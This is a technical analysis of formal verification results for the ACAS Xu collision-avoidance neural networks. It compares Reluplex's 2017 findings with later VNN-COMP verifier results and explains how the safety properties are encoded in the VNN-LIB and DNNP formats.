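Katz and colleagues do not state a time limit for these runs, though they give a four-hour limit for a separate comparison with other solvers. Reluplex ran for more than five days on one property without reaching an answer, so any limit on that run was longer than five days. The 50 hours for φ6 are weaker evidence of a long limit than they seem, because they may be the sum of several searches. φ6 covers intruders on the left and on the right, and any of the four turns could score better than COC, so checking it could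 take up to eight separate searches.

Solving times also varied widely between networks, which the averages don't show. The preprint contains what appears to be an older copy of the table, with 38 proofs and 7 timeouts for φ1 and a total time of 278,403 seconds. If the newer table adds three proofs that finished later, those three averaged almost 11 hours each, compared with about 2 hours each for the first 38.

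The entry for the single proof of φ2 looks odd. It lists 88,388 splits in 463 seconds, or about 190 per second, while every other row averages about 2 to 4 per second. Either the split count or the time may be a misprint. The table also does not identify the network.

### Why some properties took so much longer

Reluplex avoided most of the possible splits. On average, φ3 needed 1,240 splits per network, with a depth of 22. A complete tree of that depth would have over 4 million branches. The deepest search, for φ8, nested only 69 splits out of a possible 300.

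Larger regions tend to take longer, because fewer units are settled from the start. The clearest evidence comes from the tests of local robustness, where δ sets the size of the region around a chosen point. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary points on one network with five values of δ. For the slowest point, the times were:

| δ | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14,560 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
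| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.01 | 6 |

All five answers were UNSAT, so the network is robust around that point at every δ tested. Making δ ten times smaller cut the running time by a factor of about 2,400. For another point, Reluplex found an input within 0.05 that changed the network's advice, but proved that none exists within 0.025.

Region size alone does not explain the differences in running time among the ten properties, though. φ10's region is about a thousand times larger than φ9's, yet φ10 took a fifth of the time to prove. φ5 has a smaller region than φ3 but took almost 30 times as long as φ3's average per network.

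The output condition may be part of the reason. A counterexample to φ3 must satisfy four inequalities at once, which helps a search rule out cases, whereas a proof of φ5 has to exclude four competing advisories separately. The networks also differ. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout on φ7 to both the particular network and the large input region, which is the entire input space.

### How Katz and colleagues explained the violations

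φ2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tested, so each of these 35 ranks COC as the worst advisory for at least one distant, slow intruder.

Katz and colleagues report that this was "later determined to be acceptable behavior" because of the networks' strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory. That bias does not fully explain why all four turns would beat COC, as noted in the previous section.

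In effect, Katz and colleagues rejected the property rather than the networks. Whether that was right depends on the original table. If the table also ranks COC last at these inputs, the networks copied it correctly and φ2 was a bad expectation. If not, the networks are wrong at these inputs, though the error probably does little harm there. The explanation is based on the networks' general behavior and does not settle which is true.

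Reluplex found a counterexample to φ8 in which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this disagreement, so the counterexample confirmed a known fault. Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

Katz and colleagues write in their introduction that they proved, for example, that the advice is always COC if the intruder is sufficiently far away. This claim is based on the proofs of φ6 and φ10, each of which covers only one network and only intruders flying in nearly the opposite direction to the ownship. The claim is false for the 45 networks in general, because 35 of them violate φ2 with an intruder near the far end of the input range.

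### The comparison with other solvers

Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with five other solvers. Four are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers: CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat. These are general-purpose programs that check whether a logical combination of conditions, such as linear inequalities, can be satisfied. The fifth, Gurobi, is a commercial solver for linear programs, including those with variables restricted to whole numbers.

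The test consisted of eight simple queries on two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours. Each query checked whether a particular output could be at least some constant c. The paper also labels these queries φ1 to φ8, in a slightly different form of the Greek letter, but they are unrelated to the first eight of the ten properties. The table below numbers the queries 1 to 8 and gives times in seconds. A dash means the solver found no answer.

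| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSat | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Reluplex was the only solver to answer all eight queries, taking 137 seconds in total. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLU functions. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it solved. Judging by its logs, it did well when it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out otherwise.

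The comparison has two weaknesses. All eight queries have the answer SAT, so it does not test how well any of the solvers can prove a property, which is the harder task and the one behind most of the 2017 results. The other weakness concerns Gurobi. To describe a ReLU function with incoming sum x and output y, Katz and colleagues gave it two variables, b_on and b_off, that can be 0 or 1, and a very large constant M:

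b_on + b_off = 1
y ≥ 0
−M · b_off ≤ x − y ≤ M · b_off
y ≤ M · b_on
x ≤ M · b_on

These conditions force y = x if b_on is 1 and y = 0 if b_off is 1. But a solver of this type usually begins by letting b_on and b_off take fractional values. With both at one half and a huge M, x and y are almost unrelated, so the solver can rule out very little before it starts to split. A smaller M, fitted to the range of each unit, would have let it rule out more. Gurobi's five timeouts may therefore reflect this formulation as much as the solver.

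### Rounding errors

Reluplex gave up exact arithmetic for speed. SMT solvers normally calculate with exact fractions, which rules out rounding errors but is usually at least ten times slower than using floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers because a large network can require millions of simplex steps.

Reluplex guarded against the build-up of errors. After every 5,000 pivots (the steps in which simplex rewrites its equations), it put its current values into the original equations and added up the differences. If the sum exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt its current equations from the original ones with fewer pivots. Most of the experiments needed two or fewer rebuilds.

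Katz and colleagues state that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. They proved that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover the program they ran. This matters most for the 130 UNSAT results, because a rounding error could in principle have hidden a counterexample. The 36 SAT results are easy to confirm by running the networks. Katz and colleagues suggested repeating the final reasoning in exact arithmetic or having the solver produce proofs that a separate program can check.

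The extended 2021 journal version describes the same outcomes for φ2, φ7 and φ8, and still lists true soundness with floating-point arithmetic as a future goal, but it corrects the theory. Under the 2017 rules, a split fixed only the sign of a unit's incoming sum, which does not by itself force the output to take the matching value. The journal version also requires the output to equal the sum in the active branch and zero in the inactive one.

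## Which properties fail on which networks?

Of the 186 instances now in use, the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. φ2 accounts for 39 of the failures. φ3 and φ4 fail on three networks each, and φ7 and φ8 on one each. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 139 instances and found counterexamples for the other 47. The results for individual instances in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) show the same split.

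Katz and colleagues originally posed only 171 property-network pairs. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) explain in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* that the contest checks φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks because Katz and colleagues did so in later work.

### Matching instance numbers to networks

The competition's result tables number the instances from 0 to 185 without naming the property or the network. The numbers run through the properties in order and, within each of φ1 to φ4, through the networks. Property p on network N(x,y) therefore has the number

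45(p − 1) + 9(x − 1) + (y − 1)

and φ5 to φ10, with one network each, have the numbers 180 to 185.

An example log line printed by Bak and colleagues confirms this order. In it, row 73 is property 2 on the network file numbered 4_2, and the formula gives 45 + 27 + 1 = 73.

The 2017 results also support this numbering. The only failures among the φ3 and φ4 instances in 2026 are numbers 96 to 98 and 141 to 143. By the formula, these are N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9) for each property, the same networks that Katz and colleagues left out. If the numbers ran through the previous advisories first, 96 to 98 would be φ3 on N(2,2), N(3,2) and N(4,2), where Reluplex had proved that φ3 holds.

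### The outcomes

| Property | Holds | Fails | Networks on which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | 0 | none |
| φ2 | 6 | 39 | all except N(1,1), N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9), N(3,3), N(4,2) |
| φ3 | 42 | 3 | N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9) |
| φ4 | 42 | 3 | N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9) |
| φ5 | 1 | 0 | none |
| φ6 | 1 | 0 | none |
| φ7 | 0 | 1 | N(1,9) |
| φ8 | 0 | 1 | N(2,9) |
| φ9 | 1 | 0 | none |
| φ10 | 1 | 0 | none |
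| Total | 139 | 47 | |

The next table arranges the same results by network. Each cell lists the properties that the network violates, and a dash means the network satisfies every property the competition checks on it.

| Previous advisory | τ = 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COC, N(1,y) | – | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ3, φ4 | φ3, φ4 | φ3, φ4, φ7 |
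| weak left, N(2,y) | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2, φ8 |
| weak right, N(3,y) | φ2 | φ2 | – | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 |
| strong left, N(4,y) | φ2 | – | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 |
| strong right, N(5,y) | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 | φ2 |

Only N(1,1), N(3,3) and N(4,2) have no recorded violations of the properties that apply to them. Of these three, N(1,1) is subject to the most properties, φ1 to φ6.

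The 15 instances that the competition added to the original 171 account for 11 of the 47 failures. Of the original instances, 135 hold and 36 fail. Reluplex also reported 36 violations in 2017, but the matching totals are a coincidence, because its 36 were one case of φ8 and 35 of φ2, while the current 36 are one case each of φ7 and φ8 and 34 of φ2.

### Where φ2 holds, and the conflict with the 2017 result

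φ2 requires that COC is not the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Four of the six networks that satisfy it, N(1,1), N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9), have COC as the previous advisory, so Katz and colleagues had not tested φ2 on them. The other two are N(3,3) and N(4,2).

For the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, Katz and colleagues reported one Reluplex proof of φ2 in 2017, but the later competition results show two, for N(3,3) and N(4,2). At least one of these two networks therefore has a counterexample in the 2017 results and a proof in the later ones. Katz and colleagues did not name the network with the proof, so their results don't show which.

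The later proofs are better supported. In 2021, five programs proved φ2 on N(4,2): nnenum in 6.4 seconds, Venus in 10.5, VeriNet in 41.1, OVAL in 62.5 and α,β-CROWN in 64.8. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved it on both N(3,3) and N(4,2). α,β-CROWN took 12.9 seconds on N(3,3) and between 2 and 4 seconds on each of the other five networks where φ2 holds. The proof for N(3,3) may be the one missing from 2021, when the best programs completed 138 proofs.

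A single valid counterexample would invalidate all of these proofs. In the competition, a verifier that reports a violation must prove it, and none has done so for these two networks. The extra violation in the 2017 table could be a rounding error or a misprint, or it could come from slightly different bounds or network files. Running the networks on the inputs that Reluplex returned would show whether those inputs are valid counterexamples.

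A program that only searches for counterexamples can give only a lower bound on the number of failures. DNNF, a program of this kind, found 41 violations in 2021, and a simple random search found 28. A higher count for φ2 is harder to accept. If φ2 failed on 43 of the 45 networks, for instance, the total would rise to 51, and the leading verifiers would be wrong about at least four of the six networks for which they ruled out a counterexample to φ2.

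### Failures that the bias toward repetition cannot explain

Katz and colleagues attribute φ2's failures to the networks' bias toward repeating the previous advisory. The added instances weaken this explanation because φ2 also fails on N(1,2) to N(1,6), where the previous advisory is COC and a bias toward repeating it should improve COC's score. The table's penalty for ending an alert early cannot explain these failures either, because it applies only after a turn.

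These five violations may also be rarer within the region than the others. In 2026, the verifier n2v found no counterexample on any of the five networks, but it found one in less than 0.3 seconds on nearly all of the 34 failing networks with a previous turn. Small areas where the network approximates the table badly could explain this pattern. The competition results can't confirm that explanation, because they show whether a counterexample exists but not how the table scores the same encounter.

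### How verifiers settled φ1 and φ7

φ1, which Reluplex left undecided on four networks, turned out to hold on all 45. φ7, also undecided in 2017, turned out to fail.

Verifiers had settled most of these cases by 2021. That year nnenum, VeriNet, OVAL and α,β-CROWN each proved 138 instances and reported all 47 known violations, including the violation of φ7. Since 139 instances hold, each program missed only one proof and must have proved φ1 on at least three of the four networks where Reluplex timed out. In 2024, α,β-CROWN and nnenum proved all 139, including φ1 on all four of those networks.

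By 2024, proofs of φ1 had also become fast. Reluplex averaged 2 hours and 40 minutes per network on the 41 it finished, while nnenum took between 1.3 and 3.4 seconds on each of the 45 networks in 2024, using a rented machine with 64 virtual processors. The difference in hardware explains only part of the gap.

Katz and colleagues did not name the four networks on which Reluplex timed out, but later running times suggest which ones they were. In 2024, PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, took more than 25 seconds to prove φ1 on each of 13 networks. All 13 have a turn as the previous advisory and a τ of at least 40 seconds. The slowest was N(4,7), at 55.6 seconds. PyRAT took at most 12 seconds on each of the nine networks with a previous COC. If the same networks were hard for Reluplex, its four timeouts were probably among those 13.

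Reluplex searched for a counterexample to φ7 for more than five days without an answer. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found one in 0.37 seconds, Vibecheck in 1.53 and PyRAT in 1.78.

This is partly because many newer verifiers look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. They start from some input, calculate how a small change in each coordinate would affect the scores, and move step by step toward a violation. This can succeed without analyzing the rest of the input space. It can also fail, and φ7 is still not an easy instance. NeuralSAT and nnenum did not solve it in 2026.

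The counterexample shows that N(1,9) recommends a strong turn in at least one encounter with 100 seconds left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It does not show how common such encounters are, or whether the original table gives the same advice in them.

### Why φ3 and φ4 fail on the three excluded networks

Katz and colleagues probably left out N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9) because COC is sensible advice when τ is a minute or more. An encounter from the φ3 region puts numbers on this:

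ρ = 1,650 feet
θ = 0
ψ = 3.12
v_own = 1,000 feet per second
v_int = 980 feet per second

The formulas for the projected miss distance give u ≈ −1,979.8 and w ≈ 21.2. The aircraft are closest after t ≈ 0.83 seconds, when they are about 18 feet apart horizontally. With τ = 100, they then have more than 99 seconds before they lose vertical separation. If both fly straight, they will be about 32 nautical miles apart by that time, so turning would not help.

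Now suppose that N(1,9) returned these five scores. The encounter obeys the real bounds of φ3, but the scores are invented to show the check:

| Advisory | Score |
|---|---|
| COC | 1.2 |
| weak left | 3.5 |
| weak right | 3.6 |
| strong left | 5.1 |
| strong right | 5.0 |

A counterexample to φ3 must satisfy

y_COC ≤ y_weak left, y_COC ≤ y_weak right, y_COC ≤ y_strong left and y_COC ≤ y_strong right.

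Here 1.2 is below 3.5, 3.6, 5.1 and 5.0, so all four inequalities hold and the input is a counterexample. If strong right had scored 1.0 instead, the last inequality would fail and this input would not be a counterexample, although another input in the region could still violate the property.

Twelve of the thirteen programs in the 2026 results found valid counterexamples to both properties on all three networks. The violations were therefore easy to find, which suggests that these networks recommend COC across much of the two regions, not just at a few points. Proving that they recommend it everywhere in those regions would require the opposite property, that COC always has the lowest score, which is not part of the set.

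φ2 holds on the same three networks, which fits this reading. A network that recommends COC even for a close, oncoming intruder has little reason to rank it last for one that is nine miles away and barely moving.

When the previous advisory was a turn, no network recommends COC in the φ3 or φ4 region, even at τ = 100. This is expected given the penalty for ending an alert early.

N(1,6), the network for a previous advisory of COC and τ = 40, satisfies both properties. Katz and colleagues therefore placed their exclusions exactly where the networks' behavior changes. This suggests that they knew where the table switches to COC or had already tried the properties on these networks, but they did not record which.

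### Checking a SAT answer

Checking a counterexample takes very little work. The checker confirms that the input lies in the property's input region, runs the network on it, and compares the scores. One run of an ACAS Xu network needs about 13,000 multiplications. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the input, so it is valid even if the verifier has bugs.

Because of rounding, two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different scores, so a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid in one program and invalid in another. Earlier competitions accepted small violations of the stated conditions to allow for this. Ladner and colleagues point out that such a tolerance changes the problem, because a property can hold exactly as written but fail once the bounds are slightly looser. One verifier could prove the property and another refute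 it, and both answers would count as correct.

The 2026 rules removed the tolerance for inputs. In the example above, a distance of 1,499.999 feet would make the counterexample invalid, because φ3 begins at 1,500. The organizers then run the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and compare the resulting scores with the output condition. Their check has three outcomes:

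- If the scores meet the counterexample's condition exactly, the violation stands.
- If they miss it by at most 10⁻⁴, the verifier keeps its points, but the answer cannot overrule another verifier's proof.
- If they miss it by more, the answer is wrong.

Suppose COC scored 1.20000 in the example and strong right scored 1.19995. COC would no longer have the lowest score, but only by 0.00005, so the answer would fall into the middle group. Even an exact pass depends on the rounding in ONNX Runtime, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge. Rounding doesn't affect a counterexample with a wide margin.

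In 2021, verifiers did not yet have to supply their counterexamples, so the organizers judged disputed answers by comparing the verifiers' results. If one verifier disagreed with all the rest, its answer counted as wrong. Bak and colleagues noted that the lone verifier might be right.

### What an UNSAT answer rests on

The only evidence for an UNSAT answer is the verifier's entire calculation.

One way to do this calculation is with star sets, which both nnenum and NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, use. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) describes them in detail. A star set consists of a central point and several directions, with linear limits on how far one may move along them. The input region of a property is one star set. Each layer's weights shift and stretch it. If a hidden unit's sum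 can be either positive or negative, the method cuts the set in two, keeps the sum on the positive side and replaces it with zero on the negative side. After the last layer, the pieces together contain exactly the outputs that the network can produce from the input region. The property holds if none of these outputs meets the condition for a counterexample.

If a programming error loses one of the pieces, and that piece contains the only counterexample, the verifier wrongly answers UNSAT, which looks the same as a correct UNSAT.

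The number of pieces can grow exponentially, so verifiers often replace the two pieces with one larger set. If a unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output v must satisfy

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z and v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three limits form a triangle around the ReLU function. In the small network from the first section, y is the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. The upper limits for the two units, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1, which proves that y is at most 1 without any splitting.

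A proof about the larger set also covers the true outputs inside it. But if some points in the larger set meet the condition for a counterexample, they may all lie in the part that the triangle added, so the verifier has to split the problem. The proof also depends on l and u being correct, because bounds that are too narrow can exclude real outputs.

Such errors do occur. In 2021 the program NV.jl gave five answers that no other program shared, all of them on ACAS Xu according to the scores. Errors can also come from outside software. Brix and colleagues describe a 2024 case from another benchmark, where the verifier Marabou relied on the commercial solver Gurobi, which reported that no solution existed for problems where the developers expected counterexamples.

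Agreement between verifiers is therefore stronger evidence when they have little in common. The five proofs of φ2 on N(4,2) in 2021 came from verifiers that differed in this way. Among them, Venus used Gurobi, nnenum used the linear solver GLPK, and OVAL used no outside solver. An error in one of these programs would be unlikely to appear in all of them.

Many verifiers, though not all, are vulnerable to rounding errors. ERAN calculates its bounds so that rounding errors cannot make them too narrow, except in the linear solver it calls. It proved 125 of the 139 instances in 2021 but ran out of time on φ2 for N(4,2), so the evidence for that case still comes from programs without this protection.

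All of the competing verifiers also read the same network and property files. If a file contained a wrong bound or weight, they could all return the same result for a property or network that differs from the one Katz and colleagues used.

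## How is a property written so that any verifier can read it?

The ten properties describe aircraft encounters in units such as feet and radians, but the networks that VNN-COMP distributes take five scaled inputs, most of them between −0.5 and 0.5. Writing φ1 as a file for a verifier requires converting its bounds to that scale, restating the requirement as a description of a counterexample, and expressing both in a syntax that the verifier accepts.

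### From feet to scaled units

The conversion subtracts a constant μ from each input and divides the result by a second constant σ:

x_scaled = (x − μ) / σ

MathWorks lists the constants for the competition's networks:

| Input | μ | σ | Scaled range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.3284 to 0.6799 |
| θ | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| ψ | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 650 | 1,100 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
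| v_int | 600 | 1,200 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

For the angles and speeds, μ is the middle of the range and σ is its full width. For distance, μ lies well below the middle of the range, and σ is 499 feet less than the full 60,760. MathWorks does not explain the 499-foot difference, but the training distances may have started at 499 feet instead of zero. In that case φ5, which covers distances of 250 to 400 feet, would lie outside the training data.

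The three bounds of φ1 convert as follows:

(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 36,156.6 / 60,261 = 0.6
(1,145 − 650) / 1,100 = 495 / 1,100 = 0.45
(60 − 600) / 1,200 = −540 / 1,200 = −0.45

All three results are exact, so Katz and colleagues almost certainly chose these bounds in scaled units and converted them to feet for the paper. The same goes for the two speeds in φ3, since 980 and 960 feet per second both become 0.3. The other bounds of φ3 are round in ordinary units. Its distances of 1,500 and 1,800 feet become −0.3035 and −0.2986, and its angle of 0.06 radians becomes 0.0095. The bounds of φ4 to φ10 also seem to have been chosen in ordinary units. The unexplained 62,000 feet in φ6 is less clear, since it scales to 0.7004 and exactly 0.7 would be about 61,974 feet.

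The scores have a scale too, with μ = 7.52 and σ = 373.95 for all five. The limit of 1,500 in φ1 becomes

(1,500 − 7.52) / 373.95 ≈ 3.99112.

CAISAR is a program that passes one specification to several verifiers. Its tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* uses 3.9911256459. The two numbers differ from the sixth decimal on, and rounding μ and σ to two decimals would cause a difference of about that size. If σ is the full width of the range of training scores, as it is for most of the inputs, the limit is above μ by almost four times that width. This would support the earlier impression that φ1 is very loose.

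Only φ1 needs the output scale. The other nine compare scores with each other, and subtracting the same number from all five scores, then dividing them by the same positive number, doesn't change their order.

Two versions of the networks are in use, which makes mistakes easy. MathWorks' example uses a version that accepts feet and radians directly, while the competition's version needs scaled inputs and returns scaled scores. A distance of 1,500 entered unscaled into the competition's version would represent an intruder about 90 million feet away. Forgetting to scale the output limit would be harder to notice. A scaled score of 1,500 corresponds to an original score of about 561,000, so a verifier would probably return UNSAT, which would look like a normal proof of φ1.

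### Describing a counterexample

Ladner and colleagues explain that a VNN-COMP property file describes the conditions a counterexample must meet. The file therefore keeps the property's input region and negates its output condition.

Write y_WL, y_WR, y_SL and y_SR for the scores of weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The opposites for four of the properties are:

- **φ1:** y_COC > 1,500
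- **φ2:** y_COC ≥ y_WL and y_COC ≥ y_WR and y_COC ≥ y_SL and y_COC ≥ y_SR
- **φ3:** y_COC ≤ y_WL and y_COC ≤ y_WR and y_COC ≤ y_SL and y_COC ≤ y_SR
- **φ5:** y_COC < y_SR or y_WL < y_SR or y_WR < y_SR or y_SL < y_SR

The "or" enters with φ5, where a single lower score is enough for a violation.

In the older version of the VNN-LIB format, φ1 can be written like this:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.6 X0) (<= X0 0.6798577687)))
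(assert (and (<= -0.5 X1) (<= X1 0.5)))
(assert (and (<= -0.5 X2) (<= X2 0.5)))
(assert (and (<= 0.45 X3) (<= X3 0.5)))
(assert (and (<= -0.5 X4) (<= X4 -0.45)))
(assert (>= Y0 3.9911256459))
```

X0 to X4 are the scaled values of ρ, θ, ψ, v_own and v_int, and Y0 is the scaled score for COC. Each operator comes before the things it applies to, so `(<= 0.6 X0)` means 0.6 ≤ X0. All six lines must hold at once. The first five give the input box, and the last gives the violation. (It uses ≥ instead of >, so a score exactly at the limit also counts as a violation.)

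For φ3 and φ5, the output lines would be:

```
(assert (and (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2) (<= Y0 Y3) (<= Y0 Y4)))
(assert (or (<= Y0 Y4) (<= Y1 Y4) (<= Y2 Y4) (<= Y3 Y4)))
```

φ6 also has an "or" in its inputs, because the intruder may be on either side. The two sides are separate boxes with a gap in front of the ownship, and no single lower and upper limit for θ can describe both. In scaled units the boxes run from 0.1114 to 0.5 and from −0.5 to −0.1114. Together with the four possible rivals to COC, this gives the eight cases mentioned earlier.

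φ7 fails if strong left has the lowest score or if strong right has it, which makes two cases of four comparisons each. φ8 needs a little more work. It fails if neither COC nor weak left has the lowest score, so one of the other three advisories must score lower than both:

(y_WR < y_COC and y_WR < y_WL) or
(y_SL < y_COC and y_SL < y_WL) or
(y_SR < y_COC and y_SR < y_WL)

Each of the ten properties can therefore be written as a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a set of inequalities joined by "and". VNN-COMP allows this form for both inputs and outputs. φ1 to φ4 have one alternative each; φ7 has two; φ8 has three; φ5, φ9 and φ10 have four each; and φ6 has eight.

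### When a verifier accepts less

Some verifiers cannot handle the whole pattern. Marabou did not support "or" when the CAISAR tutorial was written, so CAISAR splits a property that contains "or" into parts, runs Marabou on each, and combines the answers.

Other programs can only prove robustness, which means that one output stays the highest (or lowest) throughout a region. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* adapts the properties to such a program by adding layers to the network. For φ3, the new layers keep the score for COC and replace the four turns with the best of their scores. The property then says that the second of these two outputs always wins. The layers find the larger of two scores with the formula

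max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

and repeat it for more than two. The enlarged network still consists of weighted sums and ReLU functions, so the program can analyze it like any other.

In the invented example from the previous section, COC scored 1.2 and the best turn scored 3.5. With MathWorks' reversed signs, the outputs are −1.2 and −3.5. COC is selected because its output is larger, so the input is a counterexample.

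### From source code to a shared format

Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer report in *DNNV* that the ACAS Xu networks first appeared in Reluplex's NNET format, and in 2017 the ten properties were written into the verifier's source code rather than in a separate file. Other researchers had to make their own copies. The verifiers BaB and BaBSB used a conversion to the RLV format, and RefineZono used networks in ONNX, again with hard-coded properties.

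Shriver and colleagues compared 13 verifiers. ONNX was already a common format for networks, but each verifier supported a different part of it. Most of the verifiers required properties to be written as source code or as calls to their own programming interface. Adding a new kind of property to Neurify meant writing code and recompiling the program.

Shriver and colleagues built DNNV to translate between these formats. A user supplies a network in ONNX, a property in a language called DNNP, and the name of a verifier. DNNV simplifies the network where necessary, rewrites the property in a form the verifier supports, and runs the verifier. If the verifier reports a violation, DNNV checks it by running the network on the counterexample. Shriver and colleagues report that DNNV raised the verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30 to 74 percent.

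DNNP is embedded in Python and reads much like the original definition. In DNNV's *Examples*, the file for φ3 gives the bounds in feet, radians and feet per second, then subtracts the means and divides by the ranges. It states the property itself rather than its negation, requiring that for every input in the box, the advisory with the lowest score is not number 0 (COC). A reader can check the file's bounds against the paper line by line, whereas checking a VNN-LIB file with scaled numbers requires converting the bounds first.

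VNN-COMP has instead used ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties since its second edition, in 2021. VNN-LIB 1.0 was a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of SMT solvers, and was simple enough for each team to write its own parser.

That simplicity caused problems. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that version 1.0 had no formal syntax, so verifiers accepted incompatible variants of it. It also had no formal rules for turning a file into a mathematical problem, so nobody could prove that a verifier read its input correctly. It allowed only one network with one input and one output, which was enough for the ten properties.

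Version 1.0 also gave users no way to specify what kind of numbers they meant. *Add ACAS XU property #1 in why3 syntax* (Alberti, 2021) declares the inputs of φ1 as real numbers, with 0.6 as the lower bound for distance. The later CAISAR tutorial writes φ1 with 64-bit floating-point numbers, which cannot represent 0.6 exactly, so its bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ lower. This enlarges the allowed region by roughly a trillionth of a foot. The change is harmless here, but proofs about real numbers and floating-point numbers establish different claims, so a file should specify which kind of number it uses.

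### VNN-LIB 2.0

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, along with ready-made parsers for several programming languages. VNN-COMP first used it in 2026. Every benchmark in the regular track came with a 2.0 version, and verifiers that could not read something in it used the 1.0 files instead. Ladner and colleagues want to drop version 1.0 from the competition next year.

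A 2.0 file begins with the version number and then declares the network. If the network takes a row of five 32-bit numbers and returns another row of five, the rest of φ1 starts like this:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,5]))
(assert (and (<= 0.6 X[0,0]) (<= X[0,0] 0.6798577687)))
```

The remaining assertions follow version 1.0, with X[0,1] in place of X1 and so on. The declaration fixes the type and shape, so a parser can reject a file that refers to a sixth output. Roy and colleagues also formalized the standard in the proof assistant Agda, which developers can build on to write machine-checked proofs about verifiers and translation programs.

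The declaration does not name a particular ONNX file, and its variable names need not match those inside the network. This is deliberate, so that a property file still works after someone exports the network again under different names. But the format does not record that Y[0,4] is the score for strong right, or that X[0,0] is a distance in units of 60,261 feet, so a parser will accept a file with two outputs swapped or a minus sign missing.

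### Where restatements differ

Several published versions of the properties differ from the original. Most differ only in the description, but for two of them the published material does not show whether the difference goes beyond that.

*ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV, gives the order of the outputs as COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. MathWorks' code is consistent with this order, since it treats the fourth and fifth outputs as the strong turns for φ7. CAISAR's tutorial lists strong left before weak right. The mistake doesn't affect its two examples, because φ1 uses only the score for COC and φ3 treats the four turns alike. It would matter for φ9, where the required advisory is strong left, because anyone who took that output's position from CAISAR's list would test for weak right.

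CAISAR's tutorial contains two versions of φ3, which differ when COC ties with another advisory for the lowest score. The version in the explanation allows a tie, since COC only has to score at least as high as one other advisory. The file requires another advisory to score lower than COC, so a tie violates the property. The two versions can give different answers only if COC ties for the lowest score somewhere in the region but never has the lowest score alone. According to CAISAR, nnenum proved the stricter version on N(1,1) and N(2,7), which also proves the other version on those networks.

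In MathWorks' table, φ1 requires the score for COC to stay above a threshold instead of below one, because the scores have the opposite sign and the threshold is −1,500. The condition −y_COC ≥ −1,500 means the same as y_COC ≤ 1,500. For the same reason, φ2 in that table forbids COC from having the minimum score, and φ3 forbids it from having the maximum. The change of sign also affects the settings of other programs, so MathWorks has to switch one option from "max" to "min" in an example that uses α,β-CROWN.

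MathWorks appears to have handled the signs correctly, since every answer its program gave agrees with the competition results. The program reported 137 proofs, 47 violations and 2 timeouts. The timeouts are φ2 on N(3,3) and N(4,2), the two networks for which the 2017 and later results conflict.

The same table contains two differences from the original that the change of sign cannot explain. For φ4, it gives an intruder speed of 0 to 400 feet per second, where the original has 700 to 800. For φ8, it gives the upper limit for θ as 3π/4 instead of −3π/4. That would widen the region from a 45-degree sector behind the ownship on the right to a 315-degree sector that includes everything straight ahead.

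It is unclear whether the experiment included these errors, because the published example loads its bounds from a separate file that it does not show. The results do not show this either. φ4 fails on the expected three networks and holds on the other 42, but the outcome might be the same at the lower speeds. φ8 fails with the original bounds, so it must also fail in any larger region that contains them. Printing the bounds that the program loads would show whether they contain the errors.

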